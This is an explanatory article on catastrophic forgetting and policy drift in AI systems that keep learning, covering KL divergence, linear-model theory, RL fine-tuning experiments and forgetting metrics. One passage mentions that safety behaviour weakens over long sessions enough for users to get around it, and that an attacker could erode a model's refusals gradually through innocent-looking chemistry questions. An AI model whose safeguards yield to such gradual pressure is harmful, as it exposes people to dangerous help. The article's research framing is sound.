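# Policy drift and catastrophic forgetting in AI agents that keep learning

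## What changes when a system already in use goes on learning?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks when it is trained on new ones. Researchers first measured it around 1990, in networks trained on tasks as simple as single-digit sums, and it still occurs in the large language models behind today's chat assistants and coding agents. Policy drift is a broader term for any change, good or bad, in how a system responds to the same inputs after further training. Both become practical problems when a developer wants a system to keep learning after its release, which researchers call continual learning.

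Suppose a company has an assistant that answers employees' questions. When the company rewrites its rules on travel and leave, its engineers train the assistant further on the new documents. The assistant then answers questions about the new rules well, but when a manager asks for an answer as a table, she gets one about six times in ten, down from nine in ten before the training. The engineers didn't intend this drop, which happened because the new documents contained no formatting requests. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) lists this pattern, "unbalanced specialisation", as a well-documented result of training a general model on a single domain.

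A neural network turns an input into an output using its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. A language model's policy, π(y | x), is the probability it assigns to each possible answer y given an input x. An update is any further training that changes a trained system's weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, which engineers can later test or put back into service. Policy drift is a difference in how two checkpoints respond to the same inputs. For example, when asked for a table, the old checkpoint might produce one with probability 0.9 and the new checkpoint with probability 0.6.

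Stability is the ability to keep old behaviour through an update, and plasticity is the ability to learn new behaviour. The engineers got the plasticity they wanted but not enough stability. After very long training, some networks get worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting because a network may keep its old skills and still be unable to learn new ones.

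### Intended change, harmless drift and loss

The two checkpoints will differ in many ways, and only some of the differences are forgetting. If the old rules gave 25 days of leave and the new ones give 30, the engineers intended the answer to change, and a test with last year's answer key would mark the correct reply as an error. Nobody intended or minds some other changes, such as the assistant opening its replies with a different phrase or stating the exception before the rule. Forgetting properly refers to the loss of behaviour that the company wanted to keep, such as the missing tables.

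Whether a change does harm depends on how the system is used. A new opening phrase is harmless to a human reader but may break a program that scans the replies for the old one. It is also not obvious that a learner should keep everything it has learned. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that the ideal learner ends up close to a network trained on all the tasks together, and so retains them all. They find this assumption, often unstated, throughout the research on continual learning. Under it, a learner should keep the 25-day rule.

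Pacchiardi and colleagues also separate capabilities, meaning what a system can do, from propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Honesty and the refusal of harmful requests are propensities. The table habit is one too, since the assistant may still be able to draw a table but do so less often. They illustrate how ordinary learning could cause a serious loss with a medical system that learns from empathetic dialogues and loses its ability to reason about patient privacy. An attacker could also deliberately shift a system's refusals a little at a time by asking a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions.

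### Within a session, in a store, in the weights

Training is only one way a system in use can change. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the adaptation resides, and call a system with none of them "frozen".

In-context continual learning (CL1) happens within a single session. Each turn of the conversation goes into the context window, the text the model can take in at once, and affects the replies that follow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes writing an essay with a language model. The model's first several paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them himself, its suggestions became good. This improvement was lost when the session ended.

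Storage-based continual learning (CL2) keeps the weights fixed and adds an external store that outlasts the session, such as a chat assistant's memory feature or a file of notes that a coding agent edits. For example, when the assistant Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database, according to Transformer's early 2026 news article *Teaching AI to learn*.

Parameter-based continual learning (CL3) changes the system's parameters, usually the weights, in response to what happens after release. Developers can combine the levels, and they can run CL2 and CL3 separately for each user or centrally, with one shared model. CL1 and CL2 are already widely used, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues describe CL3 as an area of active research. This may explain the observation in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) that the field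 now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

The discussion below is mainly about changes to the weights, because they are harder to undo than stored notes. An operator can read a note and delete it, but has no comparable way to remove one lesson from a network, because the lesson is spread across weights that the system uses for everything else too. Going back to an earlier checkpoint also discards whatever else the system has learned since.

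Conversations can also change a model's behaviour considerably. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite accuracy that falls as the context grows, and safety behaviour that weakens enough during a session for users to get around it. But the policy π stays the same throughout. The model answers differently because the conversation has lengthened the input x, and a fresh session brings the old behaviour back. An update changes π itself, so the same x gets a different answer in every session that uses the new weights.

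Pacchiardi and colleagues define their terms more narrowly than is usual on one point. They exclude one-off fine-tuning by a user and the release of new versions because neither involves continuous and autonomous adaptation. Both are still updates, though, and what a network forgets depends little on whether an engineer or the system starts the training run. One-off training is also where researchers have been able to observe forgetting under controlled conditions.

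### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate examples. Engineers supply requests paired with example answers, and for each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, the model computes the probability that it would have put that token next. The training error for the token is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token with probability 0.2 contributes an error of 1.61, which falls to 0.22 if training raises the probability to 0.8. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over many examples, to reduce the total error. That total does not measure behaviour that the examples do not exercise, so the assistant's table habit could fade without increasing the error that the engineers were watching.

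In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers to a request, and a person, another model or a program that checks the result gives each answer a reward. Training then makes the better-rewarded answers more likely, with the aim of raising the average reward over answers drawn from the current policy, π. These answers are called on-policy data because the current policy produced them. The examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually come from human writers or another system, so they can move the model towards answers it would almost never have given, whereas RL has to work with answers the model already produces at least occasionally. Developers commonly use both methods before release. A user who praises a reply in a chat is not doing RL, because, as Transformer notes, the praise doesn't change the model's weights.

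### The distance between two policies

To say how far an update has moved a policy, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same possible answers, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over every answer y. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

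In the example the old policy is (0.9, 0.1) and the new one (0.6, 0.4), the first number in each pair being the probability of a table and the second that of plain prose. Then

KL(old ‖ new) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23 nats,

KL(new ‖ old) = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.31 nats.

The results differ because the formula weights each answer by its probability under the distribution that comes first. KL(old ‖ new) therefore grows large when the new policy almost never gives an answer that the old policy used to give, while KL(new ‖ old) grows large when the new policy often gives answers that the old policy almost never gave.

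The gap between the directions can be far wider than in this example. If the update had gone the other way and the assistant now produced a table every time, (1, 0), KL(new ‖ old) would be only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats. KL(old ‖ new) would be infinite, because an answer that once had probability 0.1 now has none. Language models do not assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the figure would be very large rather than infinite. Losing a rare behaviour can therefore add little to KL(new ‖ old) but dominate KL(old ‖ new), and some of the behaviours that matter most, such as refusing a dangerous request, are rare in ordinary use.

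In either direction, KL divergence measures drift without separating the kinds of change described above. A corrected leave rule, a lost formatting habit and a new turn of phrase all add to the divergence. Deciding whether the drift is a loss requires a judgement about what the operator wanted.

### The early experiments

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported catastrophic forgetting in 1989. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), they trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It fell to 1% after five more rounds and to zero by round 15. Accuracy fell at first even on 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets.

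McCloskey and Cohen also repeated a 1959 study of human memory with their network. In the original study, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. People forgot the old pairs gradually, but the network forgot them almost at once. It learned both lists without difficulty when trained on them together, so the forgetting came from learning them in sequence, not from a lack of capacity.

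Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in a family of memory models. The networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones also declined or changed unevenly as learning went on. French traced the problem to the single set of weights that all of a network's knowledge shares, which also lets the network generalise.

Catastrophic forgetting can be seen as an extreme form of a more general problem, the stability–plasticity dilemma, which any system with a memory faces. Too much plasticity means that new learning constantly overwrites the old, while too much stability, as Mermillod and colleagues put it in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, means that the system cannot properly take in anything new. A lookup table, at one extreme, never loses an entry when someone adds another, but it cannot generalise at all.

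Catastrophic forgetting may also occur in animal brains. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time, as though the 8-second training had erased it. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period could later switch between them quickly. French presents erasure as only one reasonable interpretation, but the pattern matches what McCloskey and Cohen saw in their network.

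Some early evidence was reassuring. McRae and Hetherington, whose work French also reviews, found that interference disappeared in highly regular domains if the network had first trained on a random sample from the domain. Language models begin with similarly broad training on a far larger scale, but they still have the problem to some extent, and it is unclear how much the early training protects them. In 2024 the overview *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* still stated that deep networks "almost completely lack" the ability to learn continually.

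### How large an obstacle?

In 2025 this old problem became part of the argument about how close general AI is. In June, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on the Dwarkesh Podcast that November, arguing that people start out with little knowledge and rely on continual learning to get it. Researchers at Anthropic were more optimistic. Sholto Douglas, according to Transformer, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that existing training plus in-context learning "may just be enough", and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway.

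Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Patel is about what a context window can replace. Amodei gave the example of a coding agent that reads an entire codebase and so picks up in one session what might take a new engineer six months. Patel answered that a codebase is a written record of the work, which most jobs lack. He expects partial solutions first, and wrote in December 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, said that catastrophic forgetting itself is "totally curable" in an interview that Sequoia Capital published as *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. In July 2026, Harrington and colleagues still wrote that the next question for the field was how to make models learn continually.

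Developers have a commercial reason to ship such systems before anyone settles the matter, and Patel expects them to release early, broken versions. Safety testing is not ready for such releases. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warned that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, static base model, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to follow a system's behaviour over time for the same reason. If a developer tests the company assistant in January and updates it every week, the test results will describe a checkpoint that is no longer in use by March.

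## Why does training on new data undo old behaviour?

Training the company assistant on new documents adjusts weights that also produce the tables, the refusals and everything else it does. The old behaviour survives only if the changes that help with the new documents happen not to disrupt it.

### One step of training

To take a step, the training program works out, for each weight, how quickly the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, g. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error on the new data:

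w → w − η · g_new,

where the learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The step also changes the error on the old task, L_old. If the step is small, the change is approximately

change in L_old ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new).

The term in brackets is the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum, over all weights, of the product of the two rates. When it is positive, the change in weights that lowers the new task's error also lowers the old task's error. When it is negative, that change raises the old error, which researchers call interference.

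Conflicts also occur in ordinary training, where developers mix examples of many tasks. A step on a document about leave may make tables slightly less likely, but a step on a request for a table soon makes them likely again. Sequential training lacks this second step. The company's new documents contained no formatting requests, so the program never computed g_old, and the small losses added up with nothing to offset them.

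### Two weights and two tasks

A model with two weights is enough to show the process. Its answer to an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its error is half the squared difference between the answer and the target. The old task has input (1, 0) and target 1, which the weights (1, 0) solve. The new task has input (1, 1) and target 0. With the old weights, the model answers 1 to the new input, which is too high by 1.

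In this model, the gradient is the amount by which the answer is wrong times the input, so the first new gradient is (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes the weights to (0.9, −0.1). The model had solved the old task exactly, so the old gradient was zero before this step, and the old error rises by only 0.005. But the old answer is now off its target, so the old gradient becomes (−0.1, 0). The new gradient is now (0.8, 0.8), and the dot product of the two is −0.08. The formula predicts that the second step will raise the old error by 0.008. The actual rise is 0.011, because the formula is exact only for very small steps.

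| Weights | New answer (target 0) | Old answer (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), at the start | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, −0.1), after one step | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| (0.82, −0.18), after two steps | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| (0.5, −0.5), at the end | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1), never reached | 0 | 1 |

Training stops at the weights (0.5, −0.5), where the new answer is right but the old answer is half what it should be. The weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks, so the model forgot even though it had enough capacity for both.

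Gradient descent misses (1, −1) because every step is a multiple of the new input (1, 1), so the weights can only move along one diagonal. All weights with w₁ + w₂ = 0 solve the new task, and the diagonal meets that line at the point nearest the starting weights. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) explains that the same holds for any linear model with more weights than it needs to fit the new data. Gradient descent, run until it converges, ends at the solution closest to the weights it started from. Here the closest solution is 0.71 away and the one that keeps the old task is 1 away, so a small change in the weights does not guarantee a small loss on the old task.

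Repeating the two tasks reduces the forgetting. Retraining on the old task moves the weights to (1, −0.5), and another round on the new task moves them to (0.75, −0.75). The error on the old task is then 0.25 instead of 0.5, and each further cycle halves it again. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting shrinks towards zero whenever a linear model repeats a fixed cycle of tasks that share a solution, and that it does so on average when the tasks are picked at random.

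### Similar tasks and long sequences

How much a linear model forgets depends on the angle between the inputs of the two tasks. If the old input is (1, 0) and the new one is (0, 1), training on the new task changes only w₂, which doesn't affect the old answer. If the two tasks have the same input and the same target, there is nothing to change. Evron and colleagues show that at any angle between these two cases, some targets cause forgetting. The worst-case forgetting after one pass is proportional to cos²θ · sin²θ, where θ is the angle. It is largest at 45°, the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1).

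The result assumes that one solution of limited size fits both tasks. It therefore doesn't apply to intended corrections such as the new leave rule, because no weights can answer the same question with both 25 days and 30 days.

Forgetting can be much worse over a long sequence of tasks than over a pair. For any number of tasks k, Evron and colleagues construct a sequence in which a single solution fits every task, yet a model trained once on each task forgets almost all of them. Its average error comes within about 1/√k of the maximum. Each task in the sequence closely resembles the one before, so each update moves the weights only slightly and they never get near the shared solution. Most of the early tasks are nearly at right angles to the last one, so the final weights fit them poorly. The sequence is artificial, but it suggests that comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one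 could miss a loss that builds up over fifty updates.

### When capacity does run out

Suppose the two-weight model must also learn a third task, with the input (0, 1) and the target 1. The old task requires w₁ = 1, the second requires w₂ = −w₁, and the third requires w₂ = 1. No pair of weights meets all three conditions, so the model will fail on at least one task however its developers train it.

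In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) work out how spare capacity and task similarity together affect forgetting. Their model has p weights and learns two tasks in turn. Each task's data vary in d independent directions, and the second task is a copy of the first with part of the input space randomly rotated. The fraction rotated, α, measures how different the tasks are. If p is at least twice d, some setting of the weights almost certainly solves both tasks. The two-weight example, with one direction per task, just meets this condition. If p equals d, the first task alone determines every weight.

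With no spare weights, the worst-case forgetting is 2α, on a scale where 1 is the error of a model that answers zero to everything. Forgetting therefore grows as the tasks become more different, and two completely different tasks leave the model worse on the old one than if it had learned nothing. With a very large number of spare weights, the formula becomes α²(1 − α)². Completely different tasks then cause no forgetting, because their inputs are almost certain to be nearly at right angles, and forgetting peaks at 0.0625 when α = ½. Extra weights therefore greatly reduce forgetting but do not always eliminate it. Goldfarb and colleagues found the same pattern in a small neural network that learned to read images of digits, then the same images with some of the pixels shuffled.

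These formulas do not apply directly to language models, which are far from linear. A model with billions of weights also has a huge amount of training data to fit, so its size alone does not show how much spare capacity it has.

### What a perfect learner would have to remember

After training on the old task, the two-weight model had the weights (1, 0). The old task required w₁ = 1 and left w₂ free, but the same weights would also fit a task that required w₂ = 0 and left w₁ free. If the learner had stored the constraint w₁ = 1, it could have gone straight to (1, −1), but the weights alone don't contain enough information to identify that solution.

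Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) prove a general version of this point in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. They call a learner optimal if, after each new task, it still meets a set standard of performance on every earlier one. Each task rules out some settings of the weights. A future task might rule out any of the remaining settings, so the learner has to keep track of all of them, and its current weights are only one such setting.

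A learner can have perfect memory, in their sense, without keeping all the old data. Two settings of the weights are interchangeable if no task the learner might ever face would distinguish them. The learner must be able to reconstruct, from its weights and whatever else it stores, at least one setting from each interchangeable group that is still acceptable. In the two-weight model, one equation is enough. In a deep network, the acceptable settings form a far more complicated shape, and storing an accurate description of it may be no easier than storing the data.

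The theorem applies when the learner must succeed on every sequence of tasks that the setting allows, and the possible tasks are varied enough to narrow the choice down to any one group. A developer who knows roughly what the next updates will contain has an easier problem. Knoblauch and colleagues also argue that finding a common solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This depends on the form of the constraints, because linear programming finds a common solution efficiently when they are an explicit list of linear inequalities. The result about memory matters more in practice. A method that keeps only the current weights discards information it may need, and remedies for forgetting mostly differ in which part of that information they keep.

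### Agents that gather their own data

An RL agent's actions determine which states it meets next, so each update to its policy changes the data for the following update. A model that imitates a fixed set of examples gets the same inputs however its policy changes. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug, runs the tests and then writes up the change for review. If an update makes it worse at running the tests, most of its attempts end there, and it gets almost no practice at write-ups until it can run tests again. In the meantime, every training step on the tests may interfere with its ability to write up changes.

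Small errors also compound over a long task. An agent that makes the right move 99% of the time completes a 100-move task without a mistake in 37% of attempts. If an update lowers its accuracy per move to 97%, only 5% of attempts succeed, and the agent rarely reaches the states at the end of the task.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in two video games and a simulated robot arm. The paper divides the states of a task into CLOSE states, which the agent meets from the start, and FAR states, which it reaches only by getting through the CLOSE ones. An agent may begin fine-tuning with good skills for the FAR states and lose those skills while it practises in the CLOSE states.

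The robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. The researchers started from a policy that could do the last two stages but not the first two. During ordinary fine-tuning, the arm lost the last two skills while learning the first two, then relearned them slowly once it reached the later stages. Overall, it did no better than an arm trained from scratch. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the old policy on stored states from the earlier training, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

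They also tracked the loss of a single skill, pushing an object around a wall. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the policy still gave some of the correct actions a high probability, but its success rate had fallen to zero, as expected if errors compound. By 500,000 steps, the correct actions had become unlikely everywhere. The arm later relearned the skill, but the probabilities never returned to their old values, which suggests that it had found a different way to do the task.

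An experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge gave a similar result. The agent had learned to play from Room 7 onwards and then had to play from the beginning. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped during the roughly 20 million steps it took to get back there, and never fully recovered.

In the dungeon game NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues started with an imperfect copy of a rule-based program called AutoAscend. The copy scored about 5,000 points and rarely left the first level, whereas AutoAscend went much deeper. Further training with RL alone made the copy worse. Their best agent scored over 10,000 points. It was trained with RL and a penalty for departing from the copy's policy in the states the agent was visiting at the time.

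That penalty did little to protect the agent's skill at a puzzle level deeper in the dungeon, because it applied only to states the agent visited and the agent did not reach the puzzle early in fine-tuning. A penalty on stored states from AutoAscend's games protected the skill better, because the agent rehearsed the puzzle throughout. Part of the loss on this level may have had nothing to do with interference, since solving the puzzle brings no immediate reward and other strategies brought more reward in the short term. On the robot arm and in Montezuma's Revenge, the penalty on visited states failed completely. It held the agent to its old policy in the CLOSE states, where that policy was of no use.

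Here the new task included the old skills, so losing them made the new task harder to learn. This contradicts a common assumption from supervised learning, that forgetting does not matter to a developer who cares only about the new task. Wołczyk and colleagues found that the forgetting persisted at every network size they tested, up to a billion weights, and grew with the number of CLOSE states. They also warn that holding an agent to its old policy can do harm where that policy is poor.

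The loop between policy and data also helps an agent correct its mistakes. An agent that overrates an action will normally try it, get less reward than expected and lower its estimate. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) discusses earlier experiments in which researchers copied an agent that played well and went on training the copy on a fixed supply of the original's experience. The copy became unstable and could collapse, even though this seems like the safest possible update. It could not correct its estimates by trying the actions it overrated.

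### Policy churn

Schaul and colleagues measured how much a policy changes in a single training step. They studied agents that learned Atari games by estimating how much reward would follow each possible action and taking the action with the highest estimate. Policy churn is the rapid change in these preferred actions, measured as the share of states in which the preferred action changes. For a policy that gives probabilities, the measure is half the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities, so the assistant's drop from 0.9 to 0.6 on tables would count as 0.3.

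In a typical run, one update on 32 remembered moves changed the agent's preferred action in about 10% of all states. Such an agent makes about ten million updates, so on average its preferred action in each state changes about a million times. Few specialists expected change this fast. When more than 50 of them guessed how many updates it would take to change 10% of the preferred actions, the median answer was 1,000.

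Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn requires both noisy updates and a deep network in which any update can affect every state. Churn fell sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear part. It stayed high when they froze the supply of data, and also when they replaced the agent's shifting learning targets with rewards from complete games, so the feedback loop was not the main cause. Near-ties also contribute, since a tiny change in the estimates can flip a preference between two actions with almost equal values, but most churn was not a swap between equivalent actions.

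Interference explains why an update on 32 moves can affect so many other states. According to *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024), the change in a network's output on an input outside the training batch is roughly the learning rate, times the error on the batch input, times the dot product of the output's gradients at the two inputs. In the two-weight model, those gradients are the inputs themselves, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their dot product is 1. The first step therefore moved the old answer by 0.1 × 1 × 1, from 1 to 0.9.

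Most churn does no visible harm. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when the agent's play was arguably perfect. Many states allow several equally good moves, and a policy can keep switching between them indefinitely. Churn can even help, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries more actions. Agents in many games learned well with no deliberate random moves after the first 2% of training, but performance often collapsed when the researchers also kept the acting policy fixed between infrequent updates.

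Tang and Berseth emphasise the harm churn can do. Many agents train one network to estimate the value of actions and another to choose them. Churn in the first distorts the updates to the second, and churn in the second changes the policy whose value the first is estimating, so the errors can compound. Tang and Berseth added a penalty on changes to the networks' outputs for a separate batch of data. This reduced churn and improved either the speed of learning or the final performance in a range of games and simulated robot tasks. It also helped larger networks.

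The two findings can be reconciled because exploration needs far less churn than training produces. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent keeps most of the exploration benefit even if it refreshes its acting policy only once every 1,000 or so updates. Their networks had only 1.7 million and 5.5 million weights, and they suspected that policies that output probabilities would change more smoothly, so the 10% figure may not hold for language models.

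### The missing explanation

The dot product shows how much one step on new data will damage an old skill, provided someone can compute both gradients, but not why the gradients for two apparently unrelated skills should conflict. In the linear model, the reason is visible because the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap. Nobody can tell just by looking how much a chemistry question overlaps with a request to write code.

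Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the loss of unrelated old skills closely follows the KL divergence between the old and new policies, measured only on the new task's inputs. The two-weight model shows a simple version of this pattern. The overlap between its two inputs never changes, so the old answer always moves exactly half as much as the new one, whatever the new target. The pattern is harder to explain in a deep network, where the gradients change as the weights do, and two training runs could in principle reach the same new behaviour with very different effects on the old.

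The distance the weights move does not fully explain forgetting either. In a small image-classifying network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting sometimes followed small movements and did not always follow large ones. Changes in the network's internal activity also predicted forgetting poorly. The researchers suggest that new learning may disturb representations that the old skills share, or that the network may reach a hidden limit on its capacity, but they have no mechanistic account to decide between these explanations.

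## How is forgetting measured when the old tasks are known?

A developer who has a test for each old task can measure forgetting without knowing its mechanism. She can rerun the tests after every update and compare the scores. The result depends on which scores she compares and how often she tests.

### The accuracy table

Suppose a model learns T tasks in order. Let a(i, j) be its accuracy on task j, in per cent, just after training on task i. With three tasks, the scores might be:

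| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 80 | | |
| After task 2 | 60 | 85 | |
| After task 3 | 50 | 75 | 90 |

The final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (50 + 75 + 90)/3 = 71.7. It measures how well the final model performs but not how much it has forgotten. A model that reached 71.7 on every task and forgot nothing would have the same final average as this one, which lost 30 points on task 1.

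Backward transfer, which David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in 2017, is the average change in each earlier task since the model learned it:

backward transfer = mean, over all j < T, of [ a(T, j) − a(j, j) ].

Here the changes are −30 and −10, so backward transfer is −20. A positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on the earlier tasks. The average doesn't show that task 1 lost three times as much as task 2. It also makes a poor learner look good, because a model that never learned the tasks has no performance on them to lose and scores about zero.

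Chaudhry and colleagues (2018) measured the fall from the best earlier score instead:

forgetting = mean, over all j < T, of [ best earlier a(i, j) − a(T, j) ].

In the example, each task's score was highest just after training on it, so forgetting is 20. If task 1 had risen to 88 after task 2 before falling to 50, forgetting would be 24, while backward transfer would still be −20. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, use the term differently. They credit Chaudhry and colleagues with the measure but count the fall from the score just after learning, not from the best score.

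*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports three averages from the same table. Mean finetune accuracy (MFT) is the average of the diagonal, (80 + 85 + 90)/3 = 85. It measures how well the model learned each task, without counting any later change in accuracy on that task. Mean final accuracy (MFN) is another name for the final average, 71.7. The gap between the two, 13.3 points, is the average loss over all three tasks. Backward transfer averages the same losses over only the first two tasks, which gives 20 points, because the model has had no chance to forget the last one.

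Mean task accuracy (MTA) averages each task's scores from the moment the model learned it, then averages those results across tasks: (63.3 + 80 + 90)/3 = 77.8. A model therefore scores higher if it loses its skills later. If task 1 had stayed at 80 after task 2 and dropped to 50 only after task 3, MTA would rise to 80, although the final model would be no better.

Luo and colleagues' results show why one number is not enough to measure forgetting. They trained a model that reads images and text on five tasks in turn, including navigation and financial charts. With the RL algorithm GSPO, MFT was 70.1 and MFN was 55.9, which implies a backward transfer of about −18. With GRPO and a penalty on KL divergence from the old policy, the figures were 58.7 and 52.2, which implies a backward transfer of about −8. The GRPO model forgot less than half as much but had a lower final score, because it had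 learned the tasks less well.

The usual table also lacks a row for the model before any of this training. The GSPO model finished above its starting score on all five tasks, so on those tasks it forgot only part of what the training had added. But its average on 11 other benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) fell from 59.5 to 50.9. Averages of the table can't show this loss because the table had no columns for those benchmarks.

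### Counting individual answers

In an accuracy score, newly correct answers can offset forgotten ones. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They ask a model the same questions before and after training and count the answers that change. Forgetting, F, is the share of all questions whose answers go from right to wrong. Backward transfer, BT, is the share whose answers go from wrong to right, so it is never negative under this definition.

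The change in accuracy is BT − F, so gains and losses can cancel. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after an update. If it lost 120 of its old correct answers and gained 120 new ones, F and BT are both 12%, but accuracy stays at 70%. The model is now worse for a user who relied on the lost answers.

Some of these flips are luck. A model that picks at random among four options gets about a quarter of the answers right each time, but not the same quarter. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. There is then one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. If p is the accuracy before training and q the accuracy after it, both as fractions, the formulas are:

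lucky share before training = (1 − p)/(k − 1)

F_chance = (1 − p)/(k − 1) × (1 − q)

F_true = F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative.

In the example, the lucky share is 0.3/3 = 10%, and F_chance is 10% × 30% = 3%, which leaves 9% as forgetting beyond chance. The correction for BT has the same value, so the gains also come to 9%.

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no answers flip from wrong to right, F is 10%. F_chance is 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 2%, so F_true is 8%. The paper's text gives about 6% for a fall of this size, but its formula does not produce that figure.

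The correction may be too small, because it multiplies the share of lucky guesses by the overall error rate. This treats the questions a model guesses on as no harder for it than the rest. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions before and after training, and its knowledge has not changed. Under the guessing assumption, it knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the remaining 26.7%. If it guesses afresh each time, 26.7% × ¼ × ¾ = 5% of all answers will go from right to wrong by chance, but the formula removes only 1.3%. Real models often repeat the same wrong answer, which makes the shortfall smaller. Harmon and colleagues also counted only the changes that held up across repeated runs, and this stricter count correlated closely with the corrected measure. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the exact levels, and a forgetting score of one or two per cent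 may be noise.

A control group of questions can help show what kind of damage an update has done. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) taught models changed facts, then tested them on other facts up to five links away. The flip rate covered only facts the model had answered correctly before the update. Each updated model also answered 50 unrelated questions. If it still did well on those, its new errors near the changed fact were not part of a general decline.

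### What standard training loses

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, comparing each model before and after a stage of training. They used about 100 sub-benchmarks, grouped into subject categories, and ran each test at least three times. The models were openly available, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and had 3 to 32 billion weights. The table gives the range of total scores at each stage, corrected for chance.

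| Stage of training | Forgetting (%) | Backward transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining of a base model on code or maths | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

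Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is under 10% and high if it is over 20%. Most of the models were in the low range. Research on continual learning would suggest more forgetting, since seven of the ten earlier studies of language models that the paper reviews reported high forgetting.

The breadth of the training data may explain much of the difference. Models trained on a mixture of subjects generally forgot less than those trained only on maths or code. OpenMath2, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on maths problems, had the highest forgetting score, 28.8%, while OpenThinker2, which has 32 billion weights and a broader training mix, scored 2.9%. These models also differ in size and starting point, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results when there was a lot of data, and no systematic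 difference between SFT and RL.

Larger models usually forgot somewhat less. In the s1.1 family, which received a small amount of reasoning training, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7 billion weights to 3.9% at 32 billion.

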